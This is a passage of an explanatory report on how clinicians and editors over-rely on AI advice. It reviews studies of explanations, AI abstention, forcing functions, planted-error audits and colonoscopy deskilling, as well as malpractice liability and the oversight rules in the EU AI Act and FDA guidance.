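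A green light on a wrong recommendation can give the doctor a second reason to believe it, and a red light on a right one can waste time or lead the doctor to drop it. False red lights become more of a problem as the AI improves. Suppose the light turns red for 70% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. If half of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, it turns red for 350 wrong ones and 50 right ones. If only 100 are wrong, it turns red for 70 wrong ones and 90 right ones. Most warnings would then be false alarms, and doctors might learn to ignore them, as clinicians in Kenya did with an early version of AI Consult that interrupted them too often.

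### Explanations

If software shows the reasons for its advice, a doctor might notice when those reasons are bad. *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023), by Jabbour and colleagues, tested this with clinicians in 13 American states between April 2022 and January 2023. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an AI model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. Each clinician judged nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which could be due to pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

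Clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. Their accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when they saw a standard model's predictions with explanations, but fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Adding explanations to the biased model's predictions did not prevent the drop. In a University of Michigan article, Jabbour said a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it means.

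Explanations seem to help when they make an answer easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only if checking the answer took less effort than working it out. For example, a doctor can quickly look up a potassium reading in the patient's record, but to check an explanation that cites a mole's irregular border, the doctor has to judge the border again.

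*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of presenting advice. In the study, 623 members of the public judged whether moles in 12 photographs were melanomas. An image classifier gave each person ten right answers and two wrong ones. Some people saw only its answer and confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the parts of the image that had influenced the classifier, similar images, or an explanation written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023. The table shows the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the advice.

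| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong, so explanations made people follow the AI more often without making them more selective. Explanations still raised average accuracy because the AI was right five times out of six. By these figures, written explanations would do better than bare answers whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

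Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases from photographs. Wrong advice with a written explanation did not lower their accuracy, which Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes to clinical experience. But only 11.5% of the physicians' first-choice diagnoses were right without AI. Each physician saw two or three wrong AI answers, so if the same rate held for those cases, wrong advice could have changed only about 44 right diagnoses in the whole experiment. Physicians also gained less from written explanations than from bare answers, 17.7 points compared with 25.8, but DHInsights notes that the difference was not statistically significant.

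Medical students show the same pattern as the public. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025), 257 medical students in China chose drugs for patients with advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong.

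Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw GPT-4o's top two choices with a probability for each, such as 70% and 30%. When GPT-4o was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points for students who saw probabilities and 3.1 points for those who saw a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues think a convincing explanation resolves the doubt that the probabilities raise. A hospital that combines two safeguards should therefore test them together.

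*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) seems to show that explanations only do harm. The researchers gave 25 multiple-choice questions to 111 medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical training. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy* (Solan, 2026) reports that students were right 21% of the time without explanations, 23% with correct ones and 9% with misleading ones. Both kinds of explanation made students more confident, with an average of about 1.9 on a three-point scale, compared with 1.4 without explanations.

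The misleading explanations were highly persuasive. About 64% of all answers in that group were the wrong option that the explanation promoted, compared with about 20% in the group without explanations. Correct explanations can't have steered students as strongly, or accuracy would have been far above 23%. They may have pointed to an answer less clearly, which would make the experiment an unfair comparison of good and bad advice. The questions were also very hard for these students, who would have scored 20% by guessing if each question had five options. The result is a warning about beginners who can't judge an explanation, but it doesn't show that explanations usually do more harm than good.

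Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when the AI is unusually confident, or only to less skilled users. They estimate that either policy would prevent more errors than always showing explanations. They calculated this from their experiment without testing either policy, and the estimate holds only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy.

### Withholding uncertain answers

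Doctors can't defer to a wrong answer that the software withholds. In selective prediction, software gives an answer only when its confidence is above a cut-off. In deferral, the choice to leave a case to the doctor also depends on how well the doctor would do. CoDoC, a system that Google researchers described in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, uses past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the doctor's own decision and the correct answer, to learn at which scores the AI is more reliable than the doctor. For a new case, it uses the AI's score to either accept the AI's answer or leave the decision to the doctor.

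On past British mammograms, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading, without missing more cancers. But this result was calculated from decisions doctors had already made. They didn't know that an AI had declined to judge a case, and knowing might have changed their decisions.

Jabbour and colleagues tested whether it helps for AI to abstain instead of giving wrong predictions in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (2025), an experiment with 259 clinicians. Accuracy was 66% without AI, 56% when the AI gave wrong predictions, and 64% when it abstained, so abstaining prevented most of the harm to overall accuracy. But compared with clinicians who had no AI, those who knew it had abstained missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments.

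When an AI abstains, clinicians can miss more cases even if their overall accuracy stays the same. Suppose clinicians working without AI miss 50 cases of a disease among 1,000 patients and wrongly diagnose it in 100 others. If they miss 59 and wrongly diagnose 91 after the AI abstains, they still get 850 patients right, but nine more sick patients go undiagnosed. Clinicians may take an abstention as a sign that there is little to find. A clearer message, such as "not assessed", might help, but a hospital would have to test it.

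Withholding a system's less confident answers also hides right ones. Decision2Care, the diagnostic system that attaches a probability to each answer, was right in about 75% of the half of cases where it was less confident. Hiding those answers would remove about 67 wrong ones and about 200 right ones. This would improve accuracy only if doctors diagnosed those cases more accurately without the system's advice than with it.

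A chatbot that declines to judge breaking news avoids giving a false verdict, but it may still make readers doubt accurate reports. In He's first experiment, people trusted true headlines less when chatbots called them "unverifiable."

### Recording a judgment first

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A doctor who must commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can compare the two and look for the reason if they disagree. This requirement is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick judgments. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where other examples include checklists and pauses to reconsider a diagnosis.

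Xu and colleagues had everyone make two decisions about each image, to rule out the possibility that an extra step helps only because people spend longer on the case. Half of the participants decided alone and then with the AI, while the other half decided with the AI and then reconsidered with its answer hidden. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. Columbia DBMI reports that physicians' deference was especially strong when a written explanation came first.

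In Everett's experiment, however, doctors who saw GPT-4's assessment first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The two results are compatible because seeing the AI's answer first probably makes people follow it more, which helps if it is usually right. A doctor who has already committed to an answer may resist good advice as well as bad. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* describes a possible compromise in which users state a diagnosis and the AI then suggests other conditions to consider.

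Recording a first answer doesn't stop people from deferring afterwards. All the students in Khanna and colleagues' experiment recorded their judgment before they saw the advice, and explanations of wrong advice still made them less accurate. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. The measures were especially ineffective for participants who do not enjoy effortful thinking.

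A second look can also make people more confident without changing their answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms alone and then with AI. They changed their rating in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%, with most of the confidence changes being increases. No group took a second look without AI, so part of the increase in confidence may come from rereading the image or from attachment to the first answer.

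Typing a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can take little time. If it takes 20 seconds per patient, a clinician who sees six patients an hour spends two minutes an hour on it. Irritation may be a bigger problem, because the forcing measures that reduced over-reliance most in earlier research were often the ones users found frustrating or cumbersome. Busy staff might start typing the first thing that comes to mind to unlock the AI's answer. They would then lose most of the protection, and the clinic's records of their first judgments would be useless.

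### Planting errors and counting overrides

To find out whether a safeguard works for its own staff, a clinic or newsroom needs to record each person's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision. Once a biopsy or later fact-check shows who was right, the organization can calculate how often staff resisted wrong advice and how often they adopted correct advice.

*Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* made this kind of comparison for inexperienced doctors. With AI, they corrected a wrong diagnosis for 4.1% of patients and abandoned a correct one for 1.5%. Both percentages are shares of all patients, so neither is a reliance rate. The doctors missed 100 fractures with AI and 129 without it.

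If the AI is very accurate, ordinary records yield too few useful cases to measure how often clinicians resist its wrong advice. The lung pathology system was wrong in 2.3% of readings, and pathologists working without it would have been right in 28% of those. A department that makes 1,000 such readings a month would get only about six useful cases in that time.

Planting errors is a faster way to test whether staff defer to wrong advice. A clinic can take old cases with a confirmed diagnosis, attach a wrong AI answer to some of them, and mix them into its doctors' work. The software must reveal the error before anyone acts on it, and the cases must stay out of real patients' records. A newsroom can do the same with claims it has already settled, by giving a false verdict and a plausible explanation to an editor who did not work on them. Both should also include correct advice, or staff could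 get a perfect score by rejecting everything. The planted errors should resemble the AI's real ones, since obvious mistakes would make staff look better at resisting wrong advice than they are.

The number of planted errors depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a resistance rate *r* and a margin of error *d*, a 95% confidence interval needs about

1.96² × *r*(1 − *r*) / *d*²

usable cases. Suppose the true resistance rate is 65% and staff would be right without AI on 70% of the planted cases. Only that 70% counts towards the rate, so the clinic has to plant more cases than the formula gives.

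| Margin of error | Usable cases | Wrong answers to plant |
|---|---|---|
| ±25 points | 14 | 20 |
| ±10 points | 88 | 126 |
| ±5 points | 350 | 500 |

With 20 planted errors, the interval would run from about 40% to 90%, which is too wide to be useful. With 126, it would run from 55% to 75%. Ten doctors who each received one planted error a day would reach 126 in about two and a half weeks.

The formula treats every case as independent, but some doctors may defer much more than others. If each doctor contributes eight usable cases and the correlation between a doctor's cases is 0.1, the clinic needs 1 + 7 × 0.1 = 1.7 times as many usable cases. The total is then about 150, which requires roughly 215 planted errors spread over 19 doctors.

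Measuring the adoption rate takes more cases, because staff are usually right at first. If the true rate is 64%, estimating it to within ten points requires 89 cases where the doctor was initially wrong and the AI was right. If doctors are initially wrong on 30% of cases, the clinic would need about 297 cases with correct advice. Choosing harder cases would reduce that number but leave fewer correct initial answers for measuring resistance.

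Comparing staff before and after a change requires even more cases. A clinic would need about 135 usable cases in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in resistance from 65% to 80%, even if all the cases were independent. A small clinic could pool its results with those of other clinics that use the same software.

Staff who know that some of the advice is deliberately wrong may check all of it more carefully. The measured rate at which they reject wrong advice would then be higher than in a workplace that doesn't plant errors, but the extra care would be a benefit while the planting continued.

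## Skill loss, liability and the law on human oversight

Any safeguard that leaves the final decision to a person depends on that person's skill, which regular work with AI may erode. Doctors who let software search for growths get less practice at searching, so they may fail to notice what the software misses. The threat of a lawsuit could also weaken the safeguard by making doctors reluctant to overrule software even when they can see that it is wrong.

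A hospital could overlook a loss of skill if it tracked only its doctors' wrong-advice resistance rate, which is how often they keep a right answer when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 100 cases. A doctor who would have been right alone in 50 of them, and who keeps the right answer 65% of the time, corrects about 33 of the errors. If her skill declines until she would be right alone in only 30, she corrects about 20, but her resistance rate is still 65%.

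### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI programs mark suspected growths on the live video. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

Four Polish centres introduced such a program in late 2021 as part of a trial. It was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the program arrived and the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence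 interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors came to rely on the program and were less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when AI was on. Attention might recover soon after a hospital removed the software, but a lost skill would take practice to rebuild.

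A change in the patients rather than the doctors could also explain the result. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the earlier period to 1,382 in the later one, counting those done with AI. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have hurried. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex but had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

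The results with AI add to this doubt. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Dependence on the program does not easily explain this drop, because the doctors had the program during those examinations. A change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI. But the drop could also be due to chance.

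The fall was also uneven. By the paper's counts, detection dropped by 12 and 8 points at the two centres that had started highest, and by about 4 points and 1 point at the other two. Some of this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Five women among the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the shortfall in detections. The number of advanced adenomas found, the most dangerous kind, did not fall.

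The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again after their hospitals had removed the software.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
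| When they worked without AI again | On alternate dates, while still using it on others | After its removal |
| What counted as a detection | At least one adenoma | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more |
| Examinations without AI | 1,443 | 3,274 |
| Detection rate before AI | 28.4% | 29.7% |
| Detection rate without AI afterwards | 22.4% | 30.0% |

Less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, found polyps in 31.9% of examinations before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after it. The rates for experienced doctors were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's rate without AI changed significantly.

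The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Experienced doctors in Norway had 7% lower odds of finding a polyp after AI than before, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. The Polish interval is 11% to 47% lower, so a true reduction in the odds of 11% to 24% would fit both intervals.

The differences in design could also explain the results. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced doctors in their study also gained nothing from the program while it was on, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill. If doctors who get used to AI mostly miss tiny growths, counting only polyps of at least 5 mm would not show this.

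Neither study can show what effect AI had, because neither had a comparison group of doctors working without it over the same months. In Norway, the less experienced doctors examined patients over about two years on average, long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill. In a third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), one centre had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI did not decline, but ordinary learning could explain this too. A better trial would randomly assign doctors to periods with and without AI and test all of them without it.

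Even that trial would measure only how well doctors find growths without AI. Overseeing AI also requires noticing when the software has missed something, and none of these studies measured that.

### The legal cost of disagreeing

Doctors who keep their skills may still hesitate to contradict an AI system. Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (November 2026) describes experiments with mock jurors led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. The main study appeared in *NEJM AI* in June 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists facing lawsuits. One had missed a brain bleed in a stroke patient, and the other had missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

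The researchers varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the problem, and whether participants learned how often it makes mistakes. In the brain case, just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the description did not mention AI. The share was 50% when the AI had also missed the bleed and 72.9% when it had flagged the bleed. In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had flagged the cancer.

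Participants sided with the radiologist more often when they knew the AI's error rate. Only a third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and they knew how often its "normal" results were wrong. Bettelheim reports that knowing the error rates also made jurors less likely to rule against the doctor.

These figures describe reactions to a short written case. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other, and most malpractice claims settle before a trial. The radiologist was also wrong in every version, so the study measures how people assign blame after a known mistake, not how often disagreeing with AI leads to a lawsuit.

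The order in which a radiologist works also seems to matter. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team gave 282 people the brain case with a correct AI warning. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the warning, compared with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it without AI and then again with the warning. The experiment can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of forming an opinion before seeing the AI's.

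Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested a treatment decision rather than a diagnosis. They included German doctors because German courts usually rely on court-appointed medical experts, not juries. In 2023 and 2024, 2,808 people read about a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The doctor had either accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on whether to give the standard dose. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether other careful doctors could have made the same decision.

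| Dose given and AI's advice | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, as the AI advised | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard, against the AI's advice | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard, as the AI advised | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard, against the AI's advice | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing rows with the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. Among Americans, AI agreement with the doctor added 0.42 points with either dose. Among German doctors, it added 0.76 points for the nonstandard dose and a statistically insignificant 0.24 for the standard one. Among the German public, it added almost nothing for the nonstandard dose.

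Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law does not necessarily discourage doctors from using AI. They also found that no group rated accepting the AI's advice significantly lower than rejecting it, whichever dose the AI recommended. A doctor who thinks only about blame therefore has little reason to reject the advice.

An invented example shows how this can lead a doctor to act against her own judgment. A radiologist reads 100 scans that AI has flagged for possible bleeds, considers them all clear, and is right about 98. Suppose one missed bleed does as much harm as 40 needless follow-up scans. Overriding all 100 warnings then does as much harm as 80 needless scans, while deferring to them leads to 98, so overriding is better for patients. But each missed bleed could bring a lawsuit in which the records show that the AI was right, and patients seldom sue over an extra scan.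 If she gives the legal risk from each missed bleed more weight than nine needless scans, she will order follow-up scans for all 100.

In the London screening study, arbitrators dismissed cancers in 93 women and correctly rejected false alarms in 2,307 others. If they had feared a lawsuit from each of the 93, they might also have recalled many of the 2,307. Grayson Baird, a member of the Brown team, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that patients then bear the anxiety and discomfort of the extra tests.

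Legal pressure can also do good, since doctors often reject correct advice, but it pushes them towards incorrect advice as well.

The American Medical Association (AMA) wants to remove some of this pressure. According to NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice*, the AMA adopted a policy on 9 November 2026 that seeks laws to protect doctors who decline to use an AI tool or follow its recommendation. The policy would also make vendors, manufacturers or distributors liable when a defective product harms a patient. Broad protection would help a radiologist who had good reasons to disagree with the AI, but it could also cover one who ignored a correct warning without looking at the scan. Telling jurors the AI's error rate is a narrower remedy, because they can still consider whether the doctor was careful.

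### Rules for clinical AI in Europe and the United States

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires hospitals and other users to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

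AI used for emergency triage is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Diagnostic software is high-risk if it is a medical device, or part of one, that needs an independent safety assessment. The EU has postponed the duties for both. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

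Being aware of automation bias protects people much less than resisting it does. Despite their training, the doctors in Pakistan did worse with wrong advice. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and neglecting causes in the workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has to read a scan.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no general rule like Article 14. Its guidance on clinical decision support explains which software it regulates as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that advises health professionals is not a device if it meets four conditions. One is that it does not analyse medical images or signals, so breast screening software remains a device. Another is that professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that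 they do not have to rely primarily on them.

In the 2022 version of the guidance, the FDA warned that automation bias is more likely when software gives a single answer or when a decision is urgent. The current version, from January 2026, is more lenient about single answers. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against software that gives one recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate, provided it meets the other conditions. Software for urgent decisions still generally counts as a device, because clinicians would not have time to review the reasons for its recommendations.

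This approach assumes that professionals who can see the AI's reasons can judge them. Doctors in the dermatology study often could not, and abandoned correct answers when a cited passage seemed to support the AI's wrong one. The guidance also covers only the product, so it does not require anyone to read the reasons.

American rules may change again. ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* describes a draft bill that would divide oversight of health AI between the FDA and another federal office and let the FDA review software updates on a rolling basis. In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI.

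### No equivalent duty for AI fact-checks

Fact-checking is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 does not cover a chatbot that judges political claims. The list includes systems intended to influence elections or how people vote, but a fact-checking service is unlikely to describe its purpose that way.

Article 50 imposes lighter duties. Chatbots must make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Publishers must disclose when AI has generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI system's verdict without a label once an editor has approved it, and Article 50 does not set a test for whether the editor would have noticed a mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms, including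 X, to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, but it does not require a person to check each verdict.

US federal law has no comparable duty of human oversight for chatbots' verdicts. Someone harmed by a false statement can sue for defamation, but winning is difficult. In 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to an embezzlement case. The court noted that OpenAI warned users about errors and that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. Defamation law also offers no remedy for a false verdict that damages nobody's reputation, such as one that treats a fake flood video as real.

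Professional fact-checkers who sign the International Fact-Checking Network's code promise to reveal their sources and correct their mistakes openly. However, the code is voluntary, and Grok's replies on X do not come from a signatory.

### A supervisor who cannot see the errors

The power to override an AI system is of little use to someone who can't tell when its output is wrong. A hospital could train its radiologists and give them the authority and means to override the system, yet still have nobody who would notice a missed tumour. If the effective oversight that Article 14 requires includes catching individual errors, that hospital would not comply. Skill loss makes compliance harder to judge, because a radiologist who was competent when the software arrived may no longer be competent a few years later, even if the hospital's paperwork is unchanged.

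But people can supervise a system without being able to correct each answer. A radiologist who can't see the early cancers that an AI system finds can still notice that its warnings have doubled since an update, or that it is reading images from a scanner its developers never tested. She can then stop using it until someone finds the cause. Article 14 allows this kind of oversight because it ties oversight measures to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It requires people to confirm individual results only for certain systems that identify people by their bodies or faces.

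Monitoring an AI system requires different evidence from giving a doctor a veto over its results. A hospital that relies on a doctor to catch wrong answers should be able to show, using planted errors or later outcomes, that the doctor does catch them. If it relies on monitoring instead, it should be able to show that someone compares the system's results with biopsies and follow-up, and has the authority to switch it off. Patients should also know which kind of oversight they are getting, because many would take "a doctor is in charge" to mean that a doctor has checked their scan.

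The AMA's position has moved in this direction, though its chief executive, John Whyte, said in a statement on its policies that there must always be "meaningful physician oversight". In October 2026 the AMA published a framework for AI agents that perform clinical tasks. As Kallur explains in *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, the framework lets an agent's authority grow with the evidence and assigns accountability partly according to who knew of a risk and could have prevented the harm. By that standard, a doctor who had no realistic chance of noticing an error should not take most of the blame. More of the responsibility would fall on the company that built the system and the hospital that chose to rely on it.
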